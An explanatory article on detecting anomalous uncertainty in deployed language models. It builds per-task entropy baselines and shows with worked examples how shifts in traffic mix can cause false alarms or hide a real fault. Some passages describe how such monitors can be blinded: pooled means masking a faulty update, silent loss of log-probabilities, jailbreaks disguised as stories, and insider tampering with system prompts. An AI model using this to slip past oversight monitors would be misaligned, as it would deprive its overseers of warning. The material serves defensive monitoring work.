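# Detecting anomalous uncertainty in a deployed language model with task baselines and rolling windows

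## Uncertainty scores and the purpose of monitoring them

Uncertainty monitoring means recording how concentrated or spread out a language model's predictions are while the model is in use, and raising an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern. Collecting this data takes little extra work, because the model already computes probabilities for every piece of text it produces. Defining the usual pattern is harder, because a model spreads its predictions far more widely when writing a short story than when copying an invoice number. A monitor therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of task, and a rule for how far recent output may stray from that baseline before a person should look.

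### From probabilities to entropy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7, 2 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The serving software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

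The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the natural logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Dropping the minus sign gives the token's surprise, which is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Next-token entropy is the expected surprise before a token is drawn, with each token's surprise weighted by its probability: H = −Σ p log p. For the example, this is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.80 nats (1.16 bits). Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and bits are the unit for base 2. Three equally likely tokens would give the maximum of 1.10 nats, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give only 0.11. Unlike surprise, entropy doesn't depend on which token is drawn. If the third token is drawn, the surprise is 2.30 but the entropy is still 0.80. A customer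 who receives only the log-probability of the chosen token can therefore compute surprise but not entropy.

The scores can also depend on temperature, a number by which the serving software divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature sharpens the distribution. At 0.5, the example becomes 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.35 nats. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, define log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, and serving systems generally follow this convention. According to Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, both OpenAI's API and the open-source serving program vLLM typically compute the returned values from the raw logits, regardless of the temperature used for sampling. Temperature then affects the scores only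 indirectly, by changing which text the model generates.

### One number per response

A response of several hundred tokens has several hundred entropies, which a monitor usually reduces to a single uncertainty score. The simplest choice is the mean, but it dilutes a single high-entropy token, such as the year in an otherwise formulaic sentence, while the maximum preserves it. For example, a five-token answer with entropies of 0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10 nats has a mean of 0.24 and a maximum of 0.80. In a hundred-token answer where every other token is at 0.10, one token at 0.80 raises the mean only from 0.100 to 0.107. However, a longer answer is more likely to have a high maximum whatever its quality, because it has more chances to contain one high value.

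APIs that return token probabilities do so only for the K most likely tokens at each step, and K is rarely above 20. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo sum −p log p over those K tokens, average the sums over the response, and call this average the entropy production rate. The truncation biases the score downwards. In the three-token example, the entropy with K = 2 would be 0.57 instead of 0.80.

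Real distributions usually lose less than that. On 180,000 tokens from the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Moslonka and colleagues found that the ten most likely tokens left out a median probability of less than one in ten thousand. Because they sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, omitting a remainder that small lowers the score by at most about 0.0013 nats. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports larger remainders, with the top 20 tokens holding between 95 and 99.7 percent of the probability across 12 models. A missing 5 percent spread evenly over a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would lower the score by about 0.74 nats, though real remainders are not that even. The bias does little harm to monitoring as long as K stays fixed, because the monitor compares truncated scores with earlier truncated scores. But if a provider cut K from 20 to 5, every score could fall even though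 the model had not changed.

A single number also discards the order in which uncertainty rose and fell within the response. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel measured how much this loss affects the detection of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. The best classifier given only summary statistics for each response reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.43, while a small recurrent network given the whole sequence of log-probabilities reached 0.67. A monitor that tracks the mean will likewise miss a change in pattern that doesn't change the mean. But it stores only one number per response, which is easy to average and compare with last month's.

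### Repeated samples in place of probabilities

A customer who receives text without probabilities can still estimate uncertainty by sending the same request several times. One method is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. In the discrete version, a group's probability is its share of the samples. If seven of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. Without the grouping, ten paraphrases of one correct answer would count as ten different answers.

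Other methods measure directly how well the samples agree, without grouping them. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo compared one of these, SelfCheckGPT, with their own score, the entropy production rate. SelfCheckGPT, run with ten samples per question, took at least 10 seconds per response, while computing a score from log-probabilities that were already available took about 80 microseconds. The slower method was not clearly better at identifying wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they measured how often a wrong answer received a more uncertain score than a right one, where 50 percent is chance. Across four models, the result was between 70 and 81 percent for SelfCheckGPT and between 75 and 81 percent for the entropy production rate, with SelfCheckGPT higher on only one model.

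Generating extra samples is more practical for monitoring than for checking individual answers, because a monitor does not have to score every response. Generating ten extra samples for one request in every hundred adds roughly 10 percent to the volume of generated text.

### Who can see the probabilities

An operator, who runs the model on its own servers, can record the full distribution at every step. A customer who uses an API sees only what the provider returns. Chauvin and colleagues checked which endpoints return log-probabilities on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. Azure and Fireworks AI gave 5 per token, xAI gave 8, and the rest gave 20. The models with log-probabilities included every xAI model then available, several from OpenAI, and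 open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

That count dates from 2025, and the largest developers have since restricted access to log-probabilities. All of xAI's models returned them then, but xAI's *Chat Completions* reference now excludes Grok 4.20 and everything newer. At OpenAI, access depends on reasoning, the hidden working-out that recent models do before they reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide instructs customers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their customers get no log-probabilities.

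Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. By August 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, had asked on Google's forum why the newest models lacked them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Anthropic offers a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the log-probability field in the response as always empty. The layer also returns exactly one answer per request, so ten samples require ten requests.

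Customers of the most capable proprietary models should therefore plan on repeated samples, since log-probability monitoring is mostly open to operators and to users of open-weight or older models. Even where log-probabilities are available, access can end without notice. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests that had previously worked began returning an error that day. xAI and Anthropic silently ignore the parameter instead of returning a visible error, so a monitor that treats an empty field as "nothing to report" would run indefinitely without raising an alert.

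### Three questions for one stream of scores

The monitoring problem has the same form whatever the source of the scores. Scores s₁, s₂, s₃, … arrive in sequence. Up to some unknown time they come from one distribution, the normal state, and after that they may come from another. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after such a change and rarely raise false alarms.

People use uncertainty scores to answer three different questions, and much confusion comes from running them together.

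- **Is this answer wrong?** This concerns a single response, and testing a method for it requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The TriviaQA figures above belong here. They are well above chance and well short of reliable, partly because a model can also be wrong with high confidence. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo note the opposite error as well: entropy rises over mere choices of phrasing, especially at the start of a response.
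- **Is this request unusual?** Here the model may be working exactly as before on an input that differs from its normal diet. The same authors put 50 questions about an 81-page financial report to four models, with and without the pages that held the answers. The entropy production rate ranked an answer written without the pages as the more uncertain one in 73 to 91 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.
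- **Has the system changed?** This concerns the model together with its instructions and serving software, and the evidence lies in many responses taken together.

An example shows how much the first and third questions differ. Suppose a question-answering service has a mean score of 0.30 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across responses. A single response at 0.50 is worth checking, but a few such scores are ordinary among thousands of responses and imply nothing about the system. Now suppose the average of 400 responses moves from 0.30 to 0.33. No single response stands out, but the average of 400 independent responses has a standard error of only 0.10/√400 = 0.005, so the shift is six standard errors and would very rarely occur by chance.

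The third question is the one that operators and safety teams most want to answer without labelled data. Live traffic has no labels, and running a benchmark repeatedly is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite DailyBench, which ran five models through a standard benchmark four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark also covers only the abilities its designers thought to include, so it can miss the untested failures that safety teams worry about.

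Meanwhile, the systems change. Providers update their inference software, and they may adjust a model in response to new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards). Some might quietly substitute a compressed version to save money. Malicious changes could also come from an insider or through a compromised supplier. In three incidents in 2025, a modified system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. Public statements blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Customers can't observe such changes directly, and neither can a regulator who assessed the system once and assumes that the same model is still running.

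### What makes uncertainty anomalous

Uncertainty is anomalous when it departs, upwards or downwards, from what is expected for the task. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found, in line with earlier work, that text generated with too much entropy tends to be incoherent and text generated with too little tends to be repetitive. A mean entropy of 0.9 nats may be alarming in data extraction but healthy in fiction, and the reverse may be true of 0.1 nats. An alarm triggered only by high uncertainty would therefore flag story writing all day and miss a story-writing service whose entropy had collapsed.

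The expected level of uncertainty also depends on the length of the response. Cao, Valiant and Liang generated passages of up to 1,024 tokens with models from four families and plotted the entropy at each step. On human-written text, the models' average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. On the models' own output, entropy rose because each slightly odd token became part of the input for the next. They mainly tested base models, which have learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the entropy, and in the largest models it ended up too low. A normal entropy level measured for one model or typical response length will therefore not apply to another.

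## How uncertainty varies between tasks when nothing is wrong

A model that is working normally can be several times more uncertain per token on one task than on another. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) measured these differences in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, they sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, at a temperature of 1 and from only the 100 most likely tokens.

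They report the results as a branching factor, which is e raised to the power of the mean entropy per token. A branching factor of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. Taking the natural logarithm of each published figure gives the entropy in nats per token:

| Task | Qwen base | Qwen tuned | Llama base | Llama tuned | Gemma base | Gemma tuned |
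|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 0.73 | 0.19 | 1.60 | 0.24 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Sentence completion | 1.44 | 0.44 | 2.05 | 0.93 | 2.25 | 0.54 |
| Stories | 1.39 | 0.75 | 2.11 | 1.12 | 2.16 | 0.77 |

Instruction tuning lowered entropy on every task, but by very different amounts. In the base models, stories had between 1.3 and 1.9 times the entropy of code. In the tuned models, the ratio was about 4 for Qwen, 5 for Llama and 20 for Gemma. Deployed assistants are almost always tuned models, so a monitor has to account for the larger gaps.

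The order of the tasks also differs between models. Tuned Llama was more uncertain on mathematics than on coding, while tuned Qwen was slightly less uncertain on mathematics, so an operator can't assume that a model will always be less uncertain on mathematics. The figures also depend on the method of averaging. The table gives every response equal weight. Giving every token equal weight instead, which makes long responses count for more, raises tuned Llama's figure for mathematics from 0.41 to 0.57.

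### Why tasks differ

Uncertainty may vary between tasks because some offer more real choices than others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *OMNI-THINKER* that a story has many "forking tokens", places where the text could continue in structurally different ways, and that a mathematical derivation has few. They acknowledge that they have no experiments to show this. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some indirect support. In a reasoning model's solutions, a small fraction of tokens, such as "To", "Once" and "Then", had high entropy, while most of the others had much less.

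Syntax also constrains code, often leaving only one or two valid tokens. The request narrows the choices too. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) used entropy to tell model-written Python from human-written Python. When the scoring model saw only the code, its mean entropy ranked the two correctly in 56 percent of comparisons, barely above chance. The figure rose to 92 percent when the model first read a task description it had inferred from the code. An operator who computes entropies later from stored responses must therefore include the original prompts, or the scores won't be comparable with live ones.

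Estimated temperature separates tasks less clearly. In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) estimated the temperature at which a model would have been most likely to produce existing texts. With Qwen3-14B as the model and 300 texts from each collection, jokes averaged 1.10, news reports 1.10, school mathematics problems 1.09, poetry 1.01 and Python code 0.92. The figures for news, mathematics and poetry fit poorly with Mikhaylovskiy's interpretation of the gap between jokes and code as the difference between creativity and syntax. The collections also overlap. The standard deviation for code was 0.15, so a program one standard deviation above the average would have a temperature of 1.07, close to the average for jokes.

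Text temperature also differs from entropy because it shows whether a model's predictions are too narrow or too wide for a type of text. A model whose probabilities matched a type of text perfectly would give an estimate of 1, however predictable that text was. The figures from Cheng and colleagues are therefore a better guide to what a monitor will record.

### Recognizing the task from entropy alone

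The differences between tasks are regular enough for software to recognize a task from its entropies. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) applied the same conversion after every layer and recorded the entropy each time, which gave a profile of how uncertainty rose and fell across the layers.

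They then gave six small models 2,400 prompts based on children's stories, split equally between asking for a continuation, a word count, and the story's main idea or subject. Some prompts contained stories with the words in random order, to check that the profiles didn't just reflect the wording. A simple classifier, which compared each profile with the most similar ones, told the tasks apart with scores between 95 and 98, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In a second experiment, profiles also distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on the same topics, with scores of about 97 to 99.

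Most monitors have access to much less than this. When Ali and colleagues repeated the story experiment on one model using only the last layer, the score was 77, compared with 90 using all layers. An API returns at most the last layer's probabilities, so a customer's monitor can't rely on entropy to identify the task. Relying on entropy would also be risky for an operator, because a fault that changed the entropy could make one task look like another.

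### Variation inside a response

Entropy also changes within a single response. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the branching factor of Llama-3-70B shrank as the output grew longer, in both the base and the tuned version, on tasks from multiple-choice questions to news and stories. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the decline as an average tendency that not every token follows, and reports that it appears even for random strings. Cheng and colleagues also saw entropy fall with position in base models, but it stayed more level in tuned ones.

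These results conflict with the rise in entropy that Cao, Valiant and Liang found in base models. One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues sampled from only the 100 most likely tokens. This excludes the least likely of the tokens that Cao's group thought caused the rise.

The relationship between response length and uncertainty also differs between tasks. Cheng and colleagues correlated the length of a response with its mean entropy, among responses to the same prompt. In the tuned models, the correlation ranged from −0.29 for Llama's sentence completions to 0.61 for Qwen's code. A new length limit or an instruction to be brief could therefore raise uncertainty scores for one task and lower them for another.

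Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in reasoning models, whose uncertainty stayed high for a while and then dropped abruptly. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they interrupted models after each reasoning step, prompted them for an answer and measured the entropy of that answer. In the model they plotted, accuracy was below 20 percent before the drop and above 60 percent after it. Across three models, the drop came 30 to 34 percent of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52 to 56 percent on hard ones. A monitor that sampled the middle of a reasoning chain would therefore measure low uncertainty on most easy problems and high uncertainty on many hard ones.

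Uncertainty also rises and falls as agents work, which are models that carry out a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and that search results raise it more than the output of a Python program. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) found that entropy spiked at the start of each action and then gradually declined. The pattern was clearer in coding than in web research, where long, unpredictable pages kept entropy high throughout.

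Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, measured the effect of ignoring this cycle. They used a small open model to score the text of a large coding agent, and tried to predict which of the agent's actions would fail. Entropy was high in the agent's reasoning and much lower in its actions, which must follow the syntax of code and tool calls. On one benchmark, the method ranked a failing step as riskier than a successful one in about 76 percent of comparisons when it used separate statistics for reasoning and actions, and in 71 percent when it pooled them. Pooling hurt because ordinary variation in the reasoning hid small but informative deviations in the actions.

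Uneven run lengths can also distort a pooled figure. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 failed runs of one agent and found that tool use made up 61 percent of all steps, but those tool-use steps all came from a single very long run. Calculating the share for each run and then averaging the shares gave 1.3 percent.

### A worked example with three tasks

An invented service shows what these differences do to a monitor. Its traffic consists of three task types, and its uncertainty score is the mean entropy of a response in nats:

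| Task type | Share of traffic | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Code | 30% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stories | 20% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The pooled mean is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.34. Code is the only task type with a typical score near that mean.

The pooled variance is the sum of the variance within tasks and the variance between tasks. The variance within tasks is the average of the three variances weighted by share, which is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.012. The variance between tasks is the weighted average of the squared distances from the pooled mean, which is 0.5 × 0.24² + 0.3 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.66² = 0.116. The total is 0.129, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.359. About 90 percent of the variance lies between tasks, so a monitor that ignores task type mostly measures which task each customer asked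 for.

Suppose the monitor flags any response more than two standard deviations from the pooled mean. The upper limit is 0.34 + 2 × 0.359, or 1.06. If story scores are normally distributed, about 39 percent of ordinary stories exceed it. But the monitor wouldn't flag an extraction that scored 0.40, because that is only 0.17 standard deviations above the pooled mean, even though it is six standard deviations above the mean for extraction. The lower limit is −0.38, and entropy can't be negative, so the monitor would never flag a response for being too certain, even a story that scored 0.10.

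A change in the mix of tasks can cause a false alarm even when the monitor averages many responses. Suppose a publisher signs up and ten percentage points of traffic move from extraction to stories, making the shares 40, 30 and 30 percent. The pooled mean rises by 0.09 to 0.43. The standard error of the mean of 400 responses is 0.359/√400, or 0.018, so the rise is about five standard errors. The monitor raises an alarm although the model is behaving exactly as before on every task.

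The pooled mean can also hide a real fault, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Suppose a faulty update doubles the entropy of extraction to 0.20, and in the same week the task shares move to 55, 30 and 15 percent. The pooled mean is now 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1.00, or 0.35. It has risen by only 0.01, about half a standard error, so the monitor raises no alarm. But a window of 400 responses would contain about 220 extractions, and the mean for those alone would have risen by about 30 of its own standard errors.

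Pooling hides differences in real data as well. Zhou and colleagues compared two agent frameworks, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, each running the same three models, and measured how often failed attempts at a set of hard questions contained repetitive loops. OpenCode had the lower rate with every model, but the pooled rates were almost equal, at 37 percent for OpenCode and 39 percent for ZeroClaw, because the models accounted for different shares of the two frameworks' failures.

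### Separating a change in mix from a change within tasks

An operator who knows the share and mean score of each task type can calculate how much of a change comes from the task mix and how much from the tasks themselves. Let w and m be the old share and mean of a task type, and w′ and m′ the new ones. The change in the pooled mean is then:

Change = Σ (w′ − w) × (m + m′)/2 + Σ (w + w′)/2 × (m′ − m)

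The first sum is the mix part, which multiplies each task's change in share by the average of its old and new means. The second is the within-task part, which multiplies each task's change in mean by the average of its old and new shares. Using averages avoids an arbitrary choice between the old and new figures, and the two parts add up exactly to the total change.

For the faulty update, extraction's share of traffic rose by 5 percentage points at an average score of 0.15, while stories' share fell by 5 points at a score of 1.00. The mix part is therefore 0.05 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 1.00, or −0.0425. Only extraction's mean score changed, rising by 0.10, and its average share was 0.525, so the within-task part is +0.0525. The two parts add up to the 0.01 rise that the monitor recorded. For the new publisher, the mix part is the whole 0.09 and the within-task part is zero.

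The within-task part is a sum over tasks, so changes in different tasks can cancel. If uncertainty rose by 0.04 on extraction and fell by 0.10 on stories while the shares stayed the same, their contributions would be +0.02 and −0.02. A monitor should therefore check the term for each task type as well as the sum.

A change to the model often affects uncertainty on several tasks together. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on mathematics or coding, its entropy fell on all the tasks they measured, including creative writing. Training on creative writing raised its entropy. A fall across every task type therefore suggests a new model version more strongly than a fall in one.

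### When the requests change

The formula treats every change within a task type as a possible fault. This is too strict when customers start sending different requests but the model has stayed the same, because each request would have received the same score a month earlier. Still, the requests are unusual, and the operator may have good reason to want to know about them.

The clearest example is a task type that is new to the monitor. Suppose that customers of the invented service start sending contracts for translation, and that these normally score 0.30. The scores could be called anomalous because nobody has evidence that they are normal, and a safety team may want to hear about any use it hasn't tested. But the model may be translating well, and a score of 0.30 is four standard deviations above average for extraction and exactly average for code, so the alarm would depend on which category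 the software happens to file the translations under.

The formula can't settle this for a new task type, which has no old mean. Setting the old mean equal to the new one puts the whole effect into the mix part, but it would also hide a fault that had affected translation from the start. It is safer to report the share of unrecognized requests separately and not judge their uncertainty until they have a baseline profile.

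Harder requests of a familiar type are more difficult to judge, because several studies disagree about how difficulty affects uncertainty. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), four models each produced 40 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The number of different answers rose steadily with problem difficulty and was higher for problems the models got wrong.

Entropy within a response varied less regularly with difficulty. *DiffAdapt* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve for one reasoning model, with high entropy on hard problems and on easy ones that the model solved correctly. *ARES* (2025) found that correct responses had fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. So as requests get harder, a customer who measures uncertainty by repeated sampling might see it rise steadily, while an operator who measures entropy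 might see it fall and then rise.

Suppose that 30 percent of the code requests now come from a harder project, where the mean score is 0.50. The mean for code rises from 0.30 to 0.36, a rise of more than six standard errors for the 120 code responses in a window of 400. An alarm could be justified because customers are probably receiving more wrong answers, whatever the reason. However, the model hasn't changed, and responses to hard problems can have extra entropy and still succeed.

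Splitting coding requests into easy and hard ones would help, but only if the measure of difficulty comes from outside the model, such as the size of the project or the customer's own label. If the software infers difficulty from the model's uncertainty, a fault that raised uncertainty would cause easy requests to be classified as hard, and the monitor would attribute the rise to harder requests.

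A change of language raises a similar problem, but the effect depends heavily on the score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared texts with the same content in 23 languages. The total surprise of a text varied by a factor of 2.6 between languages, but the surprise per token was almost the same in all of them. The tokenizer splits text into more tokens in languages less familiar to the model, which offsets the higher total surprise.

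That comparison used texts supplied to the model. When models generate text themselves, the entropy at each step does seem to depend on the language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that entropy was low in languages with plenty of training data and substantially higher in those with little. A change of language may therefore affect a monitor of mean entropy without affecting a monitor of mean surprise.

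Suppose an operator expands into a new country, and 10 percent of the extraction requests now arrive in a language where the normal uncertainty score is 0.20. The mean for extraction rises from 0.10 to 0.11, or nearly three standard errors for 200 responses. This rise could be considered anomalous because models generally perform worse in languages with little training data, so the added uncertainty may reflect a real loss of quality. But the model and the kind of request haven't changed, and the operator already knows about the expansion. If the operator treats each language as a separate task type, the rise moves from the within-task part to the mix part and no longer triggers an alarm.

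Whether a change in uncertainty is attributed to the mix of traffic or to a fault depends on how finely the operator divides the traffic. Finer divisions remove more false alarms but leave less data in each group. Three tasks in ten languages at three levels of difficulty would need 90 baseline profiles, and a window of 400 responses would average fewer than five responses per profile.

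## Learning a baseline profile for each task type

A baseline profile records the uncertainty scores that one task type produces while the service is working normally. To build one, the operator chooses a reference period, removes known incidents, assigns each request to a task type and stores the scores for each type. Finally, the operator tests the profile on normal traffic from outside the reference period.

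### Choosing the reference period

The reference period should cover whole weeks, because customers often send different requests at weekends. It should also contain only one configuration, because a profile that mixes two does not describe either one. This means one model version, one system prompt, one temperature and, for API customers, one value of K.

The operator then checks release notes, error logs and support tickets for incidents, and plots the daily median score for each task type to find unexplained jumps. If the operator finds a bad update, they should remove all data from the affected period, whatever the scores.

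Deleting scores just because they are high distorts the baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution, removing the top 5 percent lowers the mean by 0.11 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation by 10 percent. A window of 400 ordinary responses would then average more than two standard errors above the baseline mean.

### Assigning requests to task types

The simplest way to identify a request's task type is to use the product's own structure. If each function has its own button or prompt template, that button or template identifies the task exactly, without extra computation and before the model produces a token. A general chat assistant has neither, so its operator needs software that identifies the task from the text of the request.

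A classifier trained on labelled requests can assign the task types, but even rare errors can make shifts harder to detect. In the three-task example, extraction averages 0.10 nats and stories average 1.00. Suppose the classifier labels 2 percent of stories as extraction. These stories make up only 0.8 percent of the requests labelled extraction, but they nearly double the standard deviation for that type, from 0.05 to 0.096. The monitor would then need almost four times as many responses to detect the same shift.

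Clustering can sort requests into task types without labels. The software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups requests whose embeddings are close together. Requests far from every group can go into an "unrecognized" category. However, the groups tend to follow subject matter. A request to summarize a contract may be grouped with a request to list its dates, although the model has far more choices when writing the summary. The operator must also freeze the groups, because re-clustering would redefine the task types and make the old profiles useless.

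A regression replaces separate types with a formula that predicts the score from features of the request. For extraction, the formula might be 0.07, plus 0.01 for every thousand tokens of input, plus 0.10 for a language with little training data. A 3,000-token document in such a language has an expected score of 0.20. If the actual score is 0.24 and predictions are typically off by 0.04, the response is one standard deviation above expectation. The same score would be 2.8 standard deviations above the average for all extractions.

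Regression also needs less data. For the 90 combinations of task, language and difficulty in the previous section, a formula that adds the effects together has only 14 coefficients. But the formula is accurate only if the effects do add up. If an unfamiliar language raises uncertainty much more in stories than in extraction, the formula will be wrong for both.

### Risk adjustment in surgery

Hospitals have used this kind of regression for decades, because a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more patients die. An ordinary CUSUM is a running total of deviations that resets at zero and triggers an alarm at a set limit. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* points out that, without risk adjustment, a CUSUM may react to a change in the patients even when the surgeon's performance has stayed the same.

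Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, used records of 6,994 heart operations at a UK hospital between 1992 and 1998. Each patient had a Parsonnet score, s, which combines risk factors such as age and diabetes. The first two years, with 2,218 operations, served as the reference period and gave this formula for π, the probability of death within 30 days:

log(π/(1 − π)) = −3.68 + 0.0768s

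The probability is 2.5 percent for a patient with a score of 0 and 20 percent for one with a score of 30. Each operation then adds the following amount to the running total:

W = −log(1 − π + Qπ) + y log Q

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and Q is the increase in the odds of death that the hospital wants to detect. A death counts for more when it was less expected. If Q is 2, the patient with a score of 0 adds 0.67 by dying and subtracts 0.02 by surviving, while the patient with a score of 30 adds 0.51 or subtracts 0.18.

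A chart that adjusts for each patient's risk can still give more false alarms when the patient mix changes. Wittenberg calculated the false alarms for more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a changed mix almost doubled them in some cases.

An uncertainty monitor can have a similar problem if it adjusts the expected score but not the spread. In the three-task example, the pooled standard deviation of scores around their own task's mean is 0.111. When the new publisher arrives and stories rise from 20 to 30 percent of traffic, the pooled standard deviation rises to 0.126, because story scores vary most. A limit set at three standard errors is then 2.6 standard errors away, and the chance of a false alarm above it rises from 0.13 to 0.43 percent per check. Dividing each deviation by its own task's standard deviation prevents this and gives the standardized score.

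The features in the formula must also exist before the response. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* sets the same rule for patients, allowing only characteristics that existed before the operation. If a faulty model starts repeating itself and its responses triple in length, a regression that includes response length would treat the odd scores as normal for long responses and hide the fault. The length the customer requested is a safe feature, because the fault can't change it.

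If the software assigns the task type from the request alone, a fault in the response can't change the assignment. This is harder to ensure for conversations and agents, because later requests include the model's earlier output. The operator can classify the whole session from the user's first message, and should use a separate classifier that doesn't change when the deployed model does. These measures don't help when the request itself is deceptive, such as a jailbreak written as a story. In that case, the customer's usual task type may be a better guide than the text of the request.

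### Coarse types, fine types and partial pooling

A broad task type can hide large differences between requests. Suppose half of all extractions are from invoices and half are from contracts, with mean uncertainties of 0.06 and 0.14. If both have a standard deviation of 0.03, the combined type has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A rise in the share of invoices from 50 to 70 percent would lower the mean by 0.016. In a window of 200 extractions, that is 4.5 standard errors, enough to trigger a false alarm.

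Splitting the type removes this problem and, even though each half contains fewer responses, reduces the standard error from 0.0035 for 200 mixed extractions to 0.0030 for 100 invoices. If invoices and contracts had behaved identically, the split would have raised the standard error to 0.0050. A split into equal halves makes each average more precise only if it reduces the standard deviation by more than 29 percent.

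Partial pooling is a compromise for groups that are too small to stand alone. It estimates a group's mean as a weighted average of its own scores and the mean of the larger type. The weight on the group's own scores is:

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of responses in the group, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the true means across groups. The operator estimates τ² by subtracting σ²/n, the part due to chance, from the variance of the observed group means.

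Suppose an operator divides code by programming language, with σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.05, so that σ²/τ² is 4. One rare language has six responses with a mean of 0.42, while the mean for all code is 0.30. The language's own mean gets a weight of 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6, and the estimate is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.372. Pooling reduces the standard error from 0.041 to 0.032. After 96 responses the weight would be 0.96, and the mean for all code would barely affect the estimate.

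The method assumes that the small group resembles the others. If the rare language's true average is 0.42, the estimate starts too low, and the monitor must allow for that error until more data arrive.

### What to store

The mean and standard deviation are enough for comparing averages, but a few extreme scores can distort them. Suppose nine extraction scores are 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.90, where the last score might come from a misfiled story. The mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so a new score of 0.30 would look ordinary because it is less than half a standard deviation above the mean.

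The median of the same scores is 0.09. The operator can measure the spread by finding the median distance of the scores from 0.09, which is 0.02. Multiplying this by 1.48 gives 0.03, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The new score is now seven units of 0.03 above the median.

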